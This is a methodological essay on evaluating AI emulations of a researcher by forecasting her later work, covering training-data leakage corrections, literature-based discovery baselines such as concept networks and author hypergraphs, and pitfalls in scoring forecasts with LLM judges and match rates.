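adjusted error = measured error + *B*

*B* is the average amount by which leakage lowered the error on the earlier questions. The following Brier scores are invented. The questions are like "Will she call this colleague's safety check premature?", and the tested model's cutoff is mid-2025.

| | Answers from before mid-2025 | Answers from after mid-2025 | Change |
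|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Control with a 2023 cutoff | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Here *B* is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, and the adjusted score is 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25, so nearly half of the emulation's apparent advantage over that baseline came from leakage.

The calculation assumes that, without leakage, both models would have worsened by the same 0.04. A control too weak to benefit from recent knowledge makes leakage look larger than it is. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used GPT-3.5 Turbo as a poor control, their main estimate rose to 0.055, although a better-matched control had shown no significant leakage. A precise estimate also requires many questions. If each of the four averages in the table comes from 40 questions, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of *B* is about 0.08.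 It would be somewhat smaller because both models answer the same questions, but an estimate of 0.06 could easily be due to chance.

A model does not have to remember an answer clearly to benefit. Zhang and Stadie assume that a leak moves the forecast some fraction, *w*, of the way from the honest forecast to the truth. If *b*₀ is the Brier score of the honest forecast, the leak reduces it by

*b*₀ *w* (2 − *w*)

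Suppose an emulation with no leaked information gives a paper a 30 percent chance of appearing, and the paper appears. The forecast's error, measured by the Brier score, is 0.7², or 0.49. If a vague memory of the paper moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 65 percent, the error falls by three-quarters, to about 0.12.

Zhang and Stadie checked their methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's news-style documents included the outcomes of events. One document per question lowered the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents lowered it by 0.063. At the highest dose, the score fell by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Leakage would therefore help an emulation most on surprising papers, where its success would look most impressive. The jump method found the planted leak at the right date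 but estimated its effect at 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024 on the affected questions.

### How much leakage matters

Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among current models. GPT-5.5's score fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, relative to real-time forecasts from related models. A second comparison, with models from other companies, did not detect this drop. It also showed no significant abrupt change for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6 or GPT-5.4 at their own cutoffs, but it could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

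Leakage also affects benchmarks built from research papers. *RATIO* (Sharon and Hope, 2026) tests how well retrieval models find sentences in computer science papers that could inspire a researcher's next step. Its test papers appeared between January and May 2026, after every model it evaluated had been released. Scores were substantially higher in pilot experiments that didn't split the papers by date, which is consistent with the models having seen the test papers in pretraining.

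Later training data can also make forecasts worse. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for five numerical models that forecast stock market returns. Each model has yearly versions trained on data up to different dates. For US forecasts, versions trained on up to three more years of data had larger errors than the version trained only on earlier data in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecast length. When the training data covered companies worldwide, the results were mixed, and the median effect for the US was slightly positive.

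These models learn numerical patterns, and patterns from later years may not suit an earlier market. A language model can recall what a paper concluded, so the finding does not show that leakage is harmless in an emulation. But later data could also make an emulation's predictions worse. If the researcher became sceptical of probes in 2025, an emulation trained on her later work might give her that opinion too early and mispredict her comments from 2024.

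A model may also be able to state an answer without using it in a forecast. In FinCutBench, GPT-5.6 Sol could state companies' actual earnings closely enough in 87 percent of cases disclosed before its knowledge began to decline, but in only 31 percent of those disclosed after its knowledge boundary. When Li and colleagues asked it to forecast earnings from older documents, its errors did not grow significantly more than those of an older control model. But Yan and colleagues found that later training improved the forecasts of two families of small language models. A tester therefore has to measure how later information affects the score on the emulation's own task, because finding that information in the model does not show how much it changed the score, or in which direction.

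### Checks for one researcher's obscure papers

Most of these methods need hundreds of documents or questions, but a typical researcher publishes only a few papers in two years. For an obscure researcher, the most reliable check is to use a model with public weights and score only work whose content first appeared after the model's release. If some target papers appeared before the release, the tester can use a model with public training data and search that data for the papers' titles, distinctive phrases and main results. Finding no matches doesn't prove that nothing leaked, because the data may include a summary that uses different words.

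When neither is possible, the tester can estimate the model's cutoff by asking it about the whole alignment field, and leave a few months' margin. The tester can then ask for unpredictable details from each target paper, mixed with questions about invented papers. Few people write about an obscure paper, so the model has probably seen little about it. A small leak would affect the score less but would also be harder to find, since a model may learn the paper's general conclusion without being able to repeat its title or figures.

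Zhang and Stadie's adjustment becomes practical if the tester builds emulations of many researchers by the same method. Fifty researchers with 40 scored comments each would provide 2,000 items, slightly more than the 1,646 questions in Zhang and Stadie's study. No crowd forecasts exist for such comments, so the tester would have to measure difficulty using a clean model's forecasts from the field's literature. The result would be a group average, which could understate the leakage for a researcher whose later papers were widely discussed.

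## Forecasting from the field's literature as the baseline to beat

To measure how much the deception-detection researcher's own record adds to a forecast, the tester needs a field-only baseline. The simplest is to run the same model on the same questions, with other people's papers from before the cutoff in place of her record. The tester also leaves out her name, because the model may have learned about her in pretraining. The baseline then forecasts what someone in the field is likely to work on next, in an open prediction, or what an informed colleague would conclude from the same figures, in a conditional one. If the emulation matches her on 45 of 100 questions and the baseline on 35, the person-specific gain is 10 percentage points.

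Some papers by other people will describe the researcher's views. Leaving these papers in makes the baseline harder to beat, which is a safer error than making it too easy, because any emulation looks insightful next to a poor baseline. For the same reason, the tester should try the best available methods of forecasting from the literature. Researchers have worked on such methods for about forty years.

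### Swanson's fish oil

In 1986, Swanson argued that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers and toes lose circulation in the cold. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, summarise his reasoning. One group of medical papers linked the disorder to blood viscosity, and another reported that fish oil lowers this viscosity, but nobody had connected the two findings. This way of finding hypotheses became known as literature-based discovery. Swanson looked back on this early success in a short letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989).

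Researchers at Albany Medical College then ran a controlled trial with 32 patients. Swanson quotes their conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), apparently the full report of this trial, describes a double-blind comparison with olive oil.

Swanson made his prediction about medicine by connecting findings from two groups of researchers who did not read each other's work. That separation is also a reason to expect that neither group will publish the connection soon. Someone forecasting research therefore has to look for connections that researchers are already close to making.

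### Word vectors from old abstracts

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, tested forecasts of this kind against later publications. They wanted to predict which materials researchers would study as thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity. The method has four steps:

1. Keep only the abstracts from before a cutoff year.
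2. Train a small program called Word2vec to predict the words that appear near each word. This gives every word an embedding, a list of 200 numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists.
3. Take the materials that have never shared an abstract with "thermoelectric" or a related term, and rank them by how similar their embeddings are to that of "thermoelectric".
4. Check which of the top 50 appear with such a term in later abstracts.

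The team repeated this for 18 cutoffs between 2001 and 2018. Word2vec is small enough to train a new model for each cutoff, so the baseline avoids the contamination that is hard to remove from large language models.

Within five years, researchers were eight times as likely to study a material from the method's top 50 as a random material that nobody had yet studied. But they were only three times as likely to study it as a random material with a band gap, an electronic property that most thermoelectrics need. Much of the method's apparent skill therefore comes down to the textbook knowledge that thermoelectrics usually need a band gap.

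The top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009 included CuGaTe₂, which is now one of the best thermoelectrics and was first reported as one in 2012. Researchers took about eight or nine years to suggest two of the others. Nobody had studied the remaining two by the time of the paper, perhaps because they contain toxic or expensive elements.

The method depends on a complete collection of papers. Tshitoyan and colleagues used all their abstracts up to 2018 and searched the wider literature for the first 150 predictions. Researchers had already studied 48 of the materials in papers missing from the collection, so these predictions were correct but not new. A baseline for alignment research would have the same problem if its collection left out forum posts. But adding text indiscriminately does not help, since the method worked better after the team discarded abstracts from outside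 inorganic materials science.

The method also can't make forecasts about a term until the term is common enough to have its own embedding. "Topological insulator", another property the team tested, was too rare until 2011. If a researcher's main contribution in the holdout period is a new concept, this type of forecast will miss it.

### Predicting which concepts will meet

Link prediction covers a whole field at once. The forecaster builds a network of concepts, linking any two that have appeared in the same title or abstract, and then predicts which unlinked concepts will later be linked.

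Krenn and Zeilinger (2019), in *Predicting Research Trends with Semantic and Neural Networks*, built such a network for quantum physics from 750,000 papers. They took 6,368 concepts from textbook indexes, Wikipedia and the papers themselves. The forecast uses two intervals of time:

1. Build the network as it stood in 2002, and compute 17 features for every unconnected pair. These include how many links each concept has, how many papers mention it, how many neighbours the two share, and how many short paths join them.
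2. Train a small neural network to predict from these features which pairs connect by 2007.
3. Compute the same features for the network as it stood in 2007, and have the trained neural network rank the pairs that are still unconnected.
4. Compare the ranking with the links that researchers had made by 2012.

A neural network trained only on data up to 2012 predicted links made by 2017 with an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. Krenn and Zeilinger left out pairs that shared 20 percent or more of their neighbours, because such pairs may be near-synonyms.

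The Science4Cast competition of 2021 applied the same idea to artificial intelligence. Competitors received a network of concepts up to 2017 and had to predict which pairs would connect by 2020 (*A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers*, 2022). *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) compares ten methods on this network, which has 64,719 concepts from 143,000 papers. The best method reached an AUC of 0.93. For pairs that would appear together in at least three papers, the best AUC was above 0.99, and the team could not explain why these links were so predictable.

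Some very simple methods did well too. Adding up the links that the two concepts already have beat some of the machine-learning models, and counting their shared neighbours came close to the best methods. Popular concepts keep gaining links, so a forecaster can predict much of the field's development without understanding any of the papers. Likewise, an emulation's predictions aren't evidence that it understands the researcher unless they beat such counts.

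Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, tried to predict which new combinations of concepts would be highly cited. They used more than 21 million papers to link 37,960 concepts in optics and quantum physics, and computed 141 features for each pair of concepts, 100 of them based on citations. They trained a neural network on pairs that were unconnected in 2016, using the citations those pairs had gathered by 2019. They tested it on 10 million pairs that were unconnected in 2019, using citations up to 2022. The AUC was above 0.9 for most citation thresholds between 1 and 200.

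All three networks use concept lists drawn from collections of papers that include the years being forecast, a weakness that a strict holdout test would need to correct. For example, Gu and Krenn kept a two-word concept only if it appeared in at least nine papers by February 2023. A concept that was rare in 2019 may be on the list only because it became popular afterwards, so its presence is a hint that it did. Krenn and colleagues report extra tests to rule out leakage, and the effect may be small. A tester can avoid it by making the list from papers published before the cutoff.

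More recent work replaces networks of concepts with language models. In *Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series*, Dong, Lyu and Ke (2025) trained a model with 110 million parameters on arXiv papers up to 2008, then continued its training one year at a time up to 2020, saving a version for each year. The models' vocabulary includes words from later years, but a word's entry keeps its initial values until the word appears in the training text, so later words can't influence earlier versions. They report that these models predict citation links between papers better than comparable models, including when the test follows chronological order. In 2026, *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* had models write out the ideas they forecast, and PreScience included topic trends among its tasks.

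### High scores when few pairs connect

The AUC measures only how well a forecaster ranks pairs that connect above pairs that don't, so it does not depend on how many pairs connect. This is convenient for comparing methods, but when few pairs connect, a high AUC can make a list of predictions look much more reliable than it is. In the Science4Cast data, only about 1 to 3 percent of pairs connected.

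Suppose there are 10,000 unconnected pairs, of which 100 will connect. A forecaster catches 80 percent of these and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of the other 9,900:

correct predictions = 0.8 × 100 = 80

false alarms = 0.1 × 9,900 = 990

share of predictions that are correct = 80 / (80 + 990) ≈ 7.5%

A forecaster with these rates can have an AUC of 0.85, the same as Krenn and Zeilinger reported. Its predictions are far better than guesses, which would be right 1 percent of the time, but more than nine in ten are still wrong. If 3 percent of pairs connected, about 20 percent of its predictions would be right, and if half connected, 89 percent would be.

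A shorter list from the top of the ranking will usually be more accurate, though the AUC alone does not show by how much. A list of a thousand predictions is also of little use when a researcher publishes two papers a year. The tester should therefore allow the emulation and its baseline the same small number of guesses, and report how often a random guess would succeed.

Gu and Krenn's network had about 694 million unconnected pairs of concepts in January 2023, so even a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce nearly 7 million false alarms. The pair with the highest predicted impact was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which they describe as a very high-risk bet.

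Their high AUC also comes largely from easy cases. The pairs in their test received an average of 0.029 citations each, so a model can do well by recognising the many combinations that nobody will study. To check this, Gu and Krenn tested how well the model could separate pairs with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer, using only pairs that did connect. The AUC fell to about 0.67.

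A test of an emulation can be too easy in the same way. If the tester mixes the researcher's real 2025 topics with topics from all over alignment research, the emulation can succeed by rejecting those she would obviously never take up. The wrong options should be projects that someone with her interests might well have chosen.

### Adding the scientists to the network

The methods so far use what papers are about and ignore who wrote them. Sourati and Evans tested whether information about the authors improves predictions of discoveries, which they define as first reports that a material has a certain property. If a scientist who has worked with lead titanate starts to study ferroelectricity, she is more likely than her new colleagues to ask whether lead titanate is ferroelectric. If she then writes a paper with someone who knows sodium nitrite, she may ask about that material too.

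To represent this, they built a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join many nodes. Each paper is a link that joins its authors to the materials and properties it mentions. The program then makes random walks through the papers of the previous five years:

1. Start at a property, such as ferroelectricity.
2. Pick a random paper that mentions it.
3. Pick a random author or material from that paper. In the version that worked best, authors and materials are equally likely.
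4. Pick another paper with the same author or material, and continue for up to 20 steps.
5. After 250,000 walks, delete the authors from the sequences and train Word2vec on the rest, as if each sequence were a sentence.
6. Rank the materials by their similarity to the property, and predict the top 50.

The authors still affect the result after step 5, because materials that share an author end up close together in the sequences.

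The method was on average twice as precise as the Word2vec method of Tshitoyan and colleagues for three energy-related properties. These predictions were made from papers published before 2001 and checked up to 2018. In predicting which existing drugs might treat 100 diseases, the method was 43 percent more precise than models based on research content alone.

The largest difference was for COVID-19. Sourati and Evans made predictions as of the start of 2020 and counted a drug as a success if it entered a clinical trial related to the disease, whatever the trial found. By July 2021, 42 percent of the 50 drugs chosen using author information had entered trials, compared with 12 percent of those chosen by content alone. About 7 percent of all the candidate drugs had entered trials, so the content-only method did less than twice as well as choosing at random. Sourati and Evans claim improvements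 of up to 400 percent in their abstract, but going from 12 to 42 percent is an improvement of 250 percent.

These comparisons overstate how much including authors helps, because the new method, unlike Word2vec, also ignores every word in an abstract except the names of materials and properties. When Sourati and Evans had the walks skip authors, the method still did much better than Word2vec on the energy materials. They suspect that vague words in the abstracts made Word2vec less accurate.

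A fairer comparison uses the same kind of model on the same papers, with and without the authors. Sourati and Evans made this comparison with a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between nodes:

| Property | Correct among top 50, without authors | Correct among top 50, with authors |
|---|---|---|
| Thermoelectricity | 24 | 31 |
| Ferroelectricity | 25 | 29 |
| Photovoltaics | 29 | 37 |

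Adding information about authors produced between four and eight more correct predictions. With only 50 predictions per property, any one of these differences could be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction. Walks through authors alone did much worse than walks that included materials, so knowing who works with whom helps mainly when combined with knowing what they work on.

Popularity may explain part of the COVID-19 result. The 19 successful drugs that only the author-aware method found include oxygen, calcium, iron and zinc. Each of the 19 had between about 1,600 and 90,000 mentions in the literature, while the four that only the content method found had between 20 and 398. Ranking drugs by number of mentions would show how much of the gain comes from favouring familiar substances.

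Including authors helped most for properties that few papers discuss. For properties common in the literature, such as photovoltaics, walks without authors could do about as well. Sourati and Evans suggest that scientists in a crowded field come across the likely next steps in talks and review articles anyway, while those in a sparse field depend more on personal experience and contacts. If alignment research works the same way, a researcher's record should improve forecasts most in small and new subfields.

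Discoveries also tended to come sooner when more people knew both the material and the property. Sourati and Evans measured this overlap as the number of authors who had published on both, divided by the number who had published on either. The relationship was weak for the diseases. Of the 67 that showed a significant correlation between overlap and date of discovery, all but one were negative, as expected, and the average correlation was −0.18.

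They also predicted who would make the discoveries, by ranking authors according to how easily a walk reached them from the property through one material. Of the top 50 authors, 40 percent published a discovery in the following year for thermoelectric and ferroelectric materials, and 20 percent did for photovoltaics. This is the closest the study comes to forecasting individuals, though any coauthor of a discovery paper counted as a discoverer. A stricter test would compare these rankings with a list of the people who had published most on the property, who are likely to publish on it again.

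The study shows that a forecaster can gain from information about where scientists are in the field, even with none about how they think. An emulation could similarly beat a field-only baseline because the researcher's record shows that she works on probes and often writes with two experts on lying. To find out whether the emulation has learned more than this, the tester can add another baseline that receives the field's literature and a list of her past topics and coauthors, but none of her arguments. Gu and Krenn do something similar when they restrict their suggestions to concepts from the published work of particular scientists. If the emulation does no better than this baseline, the test gives no evidence that it reasons as she does.

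Sourati and Evans also reversed their method to favour plausible materials far from the scientists working on a property. As they increased the preference for distance, fewer predictions came true, and those that did usually took longer. Yet for many properties, independent theoretical estimates of the materials' quality held steady or improved at first. The hypotheses researchers are about to pursue are therefore not always the best available, and a model rewarded only for predicting them would learn to avoid some good ideas.

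### Forecasts that change what people study

One objection to all such tests is that a forecast can cause the work it predicts. In Berkeley Lab's announcement of the 2019 study, Jain, one of its authors, recommended the method for finding "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". The paper lists 50 promising thermoelectrics. If the list persuades someone to test one of those materials, the forecast comes true as a result.

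The objection does not apply to the historical tests. A ranking that Tshitoyan and colleagues computed years later from abstracts published before 2009 could not have influenced anyone's choice of material in 2012, and the same is true of the concept networks' scores. It is a problem for predictions that were public before the work began, including the fish oil hypothesis. The trial supports Swanson's medical claim, but it is poor evidence that he could forecast what doctors would study, because he does not say whether the Albany researchers had read his argument. Other researchers reported a few of the materials on the 2019 list as good thermoelectrics while the paper was still in preparation or review, so the published list could not have influenced them.

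Publishing a forecast can also make it fail. Sourati and Evans worry that people could use their system as a "scoop-machine" to reach other scientists' next results first. If a rival used a public emulation to find the researcher's next project and finished it first, she might drop it, and the test would count a correct prediction as a miss. Sealing the forecasts prevents both problems as long as nobody involved acts on them.

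Sealing can't prevent influence from the tools researchers use. If the researcher asked a chatbot for project ideas in 2024 and followed one, a field-only baseline built on a similar model might predict the project because the two models tend to produce the same ideas. The baseline would then look stronger, and the person-specific gain smaller, than if she had chosen the project unaided. The tester can ask her which projects began this way and report their scores separately.

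## Scoring predictions against the later work

After the holdout period, someone has to decide whether a forecast came true. For example, the emulation may have predicted that "the classifier picked up features of the test questions", while the researcher wrote that "the probe learned the quiz format". Testers can score such comparisons in four main ways.

| Method | What the tester needs | Score | Main weakness |
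|---|---|---|---|
| Rate similarity | A forecast, a target paper and an LLM judge | A rating, such as 1 to 10 | A shared topic can earn a fair rating |
| Search for a match | Several forecasts, a pool of later papers and an LLM judge | Share of forecasts that match a paper | Vague forecasts match more papers |
| Pick out the real paper | The target paper and similar papers by other people | Share of correct picks | Style can identify the author |
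| Measure the text's probability | The target paper and a model whose token probabilities are available | Bits per byte | Wording dominates the score |

### Rating similarity on a scale

An LLM judge is a language model that rates how closely a prediction matches a target paper. Without guidance, its rating of 6 out of 10 could mean almost anything. *PreScience* therefore introduces LACER, a scale from 1 to 10 that the judge learns from examples. The team builds the examples automatically:

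1. Take a published paper and one of the earlier papers it relied on most. The earlier paper is the example of a 1, because it is related but clearly different work.
2. Paraphrase the published paper's abstract. The paraphrase is the example of a 10.
3. Have GPT-5 write eight abstracts in between, changing one aspect at a time, such as the task or the model's design.
4. Put five of these sequences in the judge's instructions, followed by the forecast and the real abstract to compare.

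One of the target papers finds a direction in a language model's internal activity that indicates whether a question can be answered. GPT-4o forecast a general framework for handling questions with false assumptions, which the judge rated 4. An agent built on GPT-5 forecast that simple probes would find such a direction and that the direction could make the model decline to answer, which the judge rated 9. Both had received the list of papers that the target paper drew on, which included work on how models represent true and false statements.

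The PreScience team compared LACER with 250 rankings in which experts ordered abstracts by their similarity to a real one. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. LACER's agreement with the experts was 0.53, close to the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.57. ROUGE-L, an older measure that counts words appearing in the same order in both texts, reached only 0.27. However, the experts were PreScience's authors, and they ranked abstracts for only ten target papers.

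A forecast that earns a LACER score of 4 may contain nothing new. When the team submitted one of the target paper's own references as the forecast, the average score was 4.3, even though the example given for a score of 1 is also a reference. A random paper from the same category averaged 1.3. Scores also depend on the judge. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge instead of GPT-5, the average for GPT-5's forecasts fell from 5.66 to 4.65, and GPT-5 dropped from first to fourth among eight models. The two judges agreed fairly well on the overall ranking, but a tester shouldn't compare scores from different judges or trust a lead of a tenth of a point.

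A single rating also combines layers that the tester wants to keep apart. An emulation could predict the deception paper's topic and method, get its conclusion backwards, and still receive a respectable score. Rating each layer separately would show which parts of the work the emulation can predict. The PreScience team had earlier averaged similar ratings, for a paper's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and type of contribution, but the average agreed less well with experts than LACER did. This is a reason not to merge the layer ratings into one number.

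### Searching the later papers for a match

LACER compares a forecast with one chosen paper, but an open prediction has no paper assigned to it. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* introduces a benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, that looks for a match among all the later papers on a topic. It has 624 episodes, one for each combination of 52 machine-learning topics and 12 monthly cutoffs. In each episode, a model reads earlier papers on the topic and writes five ideas. The scoring then has four steps:

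1. Compute embeddings of each idea and of every paper on the topic from roughly the next three months, and find the ten papers closest to the idea.
2. Have a judge rate each of the ten from 0 to 3 on whether it addresses the same problem, whether it uses the same method, and how fully it carries out what was specific to the idea.
3. Count a match if the ratings for problem and method add up to at least 5 and the rating for specificity is at least 2.
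4. Credit each paper to one idea at most.

An episode is a hit if at least one of the five ideas has a match. In one example, a model predicted a system that would search automatically for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a language model break its rules, and plan its tactics over several turns of conversation. The judge gave two later papers the same ratings for problem and method. It accepted the paper whose system chose from a fixed set of attacks, but rejected the paper whose system discovered its own strategies because that paper scored one point lower on specificity.

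Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, use a similar search for their Future Alignment Score (FAS). A judge rates the proposal against each of the ten closest later papers on a scale from 1 to 10, and the score is the highest of these ratings:

FAS(proposal) = max over the ten papers of rating(proposal, paper)

They take the maximum because a good forecast needs to anticipate only one real direction. An average would favour generic proposals that are somewhat similar to everything in the neighbourhood. They acknowledge that the score still rewards mainstream work, since an original proposal that nobody pursues gets a low score however good it is.

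Wang and colleagues also rescored 300 proposals after changing parts of the procedure. When they searched five papers instead of ten, the new scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the old ones. When they used a smaller embedding model or a weaker judge, the correlation was about 0.71. The three systems they were comparing stayed in the same order each time. The score therefore seems adequate for comparing systems over hundreds of proposals, but less adequate for deciding whether a particular forecast came true, and a test of one researcher depends on a few such decisions.

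With one researcher, the tester can skip the embedding search. If the researcher published two papers and fifty comments in a year, five forecasts produce only 260 pairs, and the judge can read them all. This removes the risk that the search misses a match because the two texts use different words.

### Picking out the real paper

The tester can also hide the researcher's paper among decoys. For example, the tester might mix the researcher's 2025 paper on probes with nine papers on deception detection that other people wrote in the same months. The tester removes names, acknowledgements and references to the authors' own earlier work from all ten, then asks the emulation to pick the one most likely to be the researcher's.

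Asking the emulation to pick the researcher's real paper from a set of ten tests recognition, which is easier than prediction. In a stricter version, the emulation makes its forecast before seeing the papers, and a judge picks the paper closest to the forecast. Both versions are scored by the share of correct picks, which would average 10 percent with random guessing. With 20 sets, random guessing would get five or more right about 4 percent of the time, so five correct picks would be weak evidence and ten would be strong.

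If the decoys are similar enough to the real paper, the field-only baseline, which forecasts without the researcher's record, should pick her paper only slightly more often than chance. If it succeeds 30 percent of the time, the real papers probably stand out for some ordinary reason, such as being on the most popular topic.

Style is the more serious problem. Researchers have favourite phrases, ways of structuring an abstract, and names for their own concepts. An emulation given 300 of a researcher's posts may recognise these without modelling any of her arguments.

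### Measuring the probability of the real text

The fourth method needs no judge. The tester gives the model the researcher's record, then her real text, and adds up how surprising the model finds each token. If the text has *B* bytes (one for each ordinary English letter or space) and the model gives token *i* the probability *pᵢ*, then

bits per byte = −(1/*B*) Σ log₂ *pᵢ*

Dividing by the number of bytes in the text lets the tester compare models that split text into tokens differently. The tester needs access to the probabilities, which models with public weights provide and many commercial services do not.

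The weakness of scoring by bits per byte is that a text contains far more wording than judgement. Suppose a 3,000-byte post takes 0.80 bits per byte to encode without the researcher's record and 0.77 with it. The record has reduced the total by 0.03 × 3,000 = 90 bits. But if the record doubles the probability of her conclusion, from 35 to 70 percent, this reduces the total by only one bit. Nearly all of the 90 bits could come from better predictions of her spelling, formatting and stock phrases. Leakage of the later work would also lower the bits per byte.

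The measure is more useful on short passages that differ only in their claims. The tester can give the model the question, the method and the results, then compare the probabilities it assigns to several conclusions written in the same neutral style and at about the same length. If the researcher's real conclusion is 3 bits less surprising than an alternative, the model assigns it eight (2³) times the probability.

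### How vague forecasts win

The IdeaForecastBench results show that a high match rate can be misleading. The benchmark gave each model a one-paragraph summary of recent papers and asked for forecasts. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights, scored a hit in 94.9 percent of episodes, while GPT-4.1, a more capable commercial model, scored one in 75.6 percent.

To see whether Qwen's ideas were simply vaguer, the team had GPT-4.1-mini rate 832 forecasts from several models without seeing the later papers or who wrote each forecast. It gave each forecast four scores from 0 to 3, for how specific the problem, method and setting were and how easily someone could test the idea. The team measured breadth by subtracting the total from 12. In the forecasts made from summaries, GPT-4.1's ideas averaged 3.6 for breadth and Qwen's averaged 6.6. Across all rated forecasts, 20.5 percent of the narrowest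 group matched a later paper, compared with 40.6 percent of the broadest.

This doesn't prove that breadth caused Qwen's lead. The two models' forecasts overlapped so little in breadth that the IdeaForecastBench team had few comparable ones, and the team declines to estimate how much of the gap breadth explains. Breadth also can't fully explain match rates. When Qwen worked directly from abstracts, its forecasts were about as broad as GPT-4.1's from summaries (3.9 against 3.6), but it scored hits in only 57.1 percent of episodes. A system the team had trained for the task made the broadest forecasts and scored hits in 54.5 percent.

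The same doubt applies to the benefit of summaries. Switching GPT-4.1 from abstracts to a summary raised its hit rate from 48.7 to 75.6 percent, but also raised the breadth of its forecasts from 1.1 to 3.6. The summary may have helped GPT-4.1 predict the field's direction, or it may have removed the details that would have made its forecasts specific enough to be wrong.

A stricter judge doesn't solve the problem. When the team required the top rating for specificity, Qwen's lead shrank only from 19 to 16 percentage points. That rating measures how fully a paper carries out the idea, so even a vague idea can receive it.

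The number of later papers matters as well. An average episode had 313 papers to match. If one paper in a hundred would satisfy a forecast, and the papers are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99³¹³ ≈ 0.96

The same forecast would have a 2 percent chance of matching at least one of a researcher's two papers, and about a 41 percent chance if her fifty comments were also included. Testers should therefore score papers and comments separately, and compare emulations only on pools of the same size.

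### Giving more credit to narrow forecasts

One remedy is to reward a correct forecast according to how few papers would have satisfied it. The rule below is an illustration and not part of either benchmark. If a share *q* of comparable papers would satisfy the forecast, a correct one earns

credit = log₂(1/*q*)

A forecast that comes true scores log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits, if one paper in five would satisfy it, and about 10 bits if one in a thousand would.

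The tester can estimate *q* by having the judge compare the forecast with papers that other people published during the holdout period. If none of 300 papers satisfies the forecast, the true share is probably below 1 percent, but the tester can't tell whether it is as low as one in a thousand. A prudent tester would therefore limit the credit to log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits.

The choice of comparison papers determines what the emulation gets credit for. The forecast "she will write about probes" would score several bits if the comparison papers came from all of alignment research, where few papers concern probes, but almost nothing if they came from people who already work on probes.

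This simple rule has a flaw, because an emulation could list a thousand narrow forecasts and collect credit for the few that come true. To prevent this, the tester can require a probability, *p*, for each forecast and also score the failures:

credit if true = log₂(*p* / *q*)

credit if false = log₂((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*))

An emulation that gives the vague forecast a probability of 20 percent, the same as its *q*, gets no credit whether the forecast is right or wrong. If it gives that forecast 90 percent, it gains 2.2 bits when the forecast is right and loses 3 when it is wrong. If it gives the one-in-a-thousand forecast 10 percent, it gains 6.6 bits when the forecast is right and loses only 0.15 when it is wrong. Inflating the probabilities doesn't help in the long run, because the emulation's average credit is highest when it states its actual estimates.

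### Checking the judge

All of this depends on the judge recognising a match, and people disagree about matches too. In an earlier IdeaForecastBench experiment, eight annotators decided whether ideas matched papers. For the 30 pairs that at least two of them labelled, the team measured agreement with kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The annotators' kappa was 0.135.

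The eight annotators also accepted only about 46 percent of the matches that the LLM judge had found, but they had received only brief instructions, while the judge had detailed definitions and worked examples. In a previous check, one expert accepted 36 of 40 matches, or 90 percent, but that expert reconsidered disagreements after reading the judge's reasons, which may have changed some of the answers. Neither figure applies directly to the 94.9 percent result, since both studies used earlier forecasts and a different judge.

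High agreement between two LLM judges can make them look more reliable than they are. On GPT-4.1's summary-based forecasts, the benchmark's two judges agreed on about 95 percent of pairs, but their kappa was 0.54. Most pairs obviously don't match, so the judges would have agreed on about 89 percent by chance. They could also share a mistake, such as accepting vague forecasts too readily.

Small changes to the scoring rule can greatly change the hit rate. For forecasts by a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, requiring the top specificity rating cut the hit rate from 53.2 to 5.0 percent under one judge and from 49.8 to 19.1 percent under the other. Testers who chose the threshold after seeing the results could pick one that favored the conclusion they wanted, so they have to fix it when they seal the forecasts.

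When the test covers a single researcher, people can check much of the judge's work. Two colleagues could independently rate 100 pairs, using the judge's instructions and without seeing its answers. If they often disagree, the instructions need more examples before anyone scores the real test. The researcher is the best authority on whether a prediction captures her view, provided the tester mixes the emulation's predictions with the baselines' and removes the labels.

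### Shared wording and shared judgement

A judge can mistake a prediction that sounds like the researcher for one that matches the researcher's views. As *PreScience*'s announcement points out, two abstracts can share much of their vocabulary and describe different work, or report closely related results in different words. Emulations make the judge's mistake more likely, because training a model on someone's writing teaches it their phrases along with their ideas.

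Suppose the researcher wrote, "Probes that do well on quiz questions tell us little about lies in real use, so this safety check is premature." The model of her predicts, "Probes that do well on quiz questions tell us something about lies in real use, so this safety check is overdue." The two sentences share most of their words but reach opposite conclusions. A colleague's forecast that "these classifiers will not generalise, and nobody should rely on them yet" matches her judgement but uses almost none of her words.

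PreScience's scores show that similar wording doesn't guarantee similar content. By ROUGE-L, 20 percent of the words in a small fine-tuned model's abstracts appeared in the same order in the real ones, compared with 11 percent for GPT-5, but the small model's abstracts scored much lower than GPT-5's on LACER.

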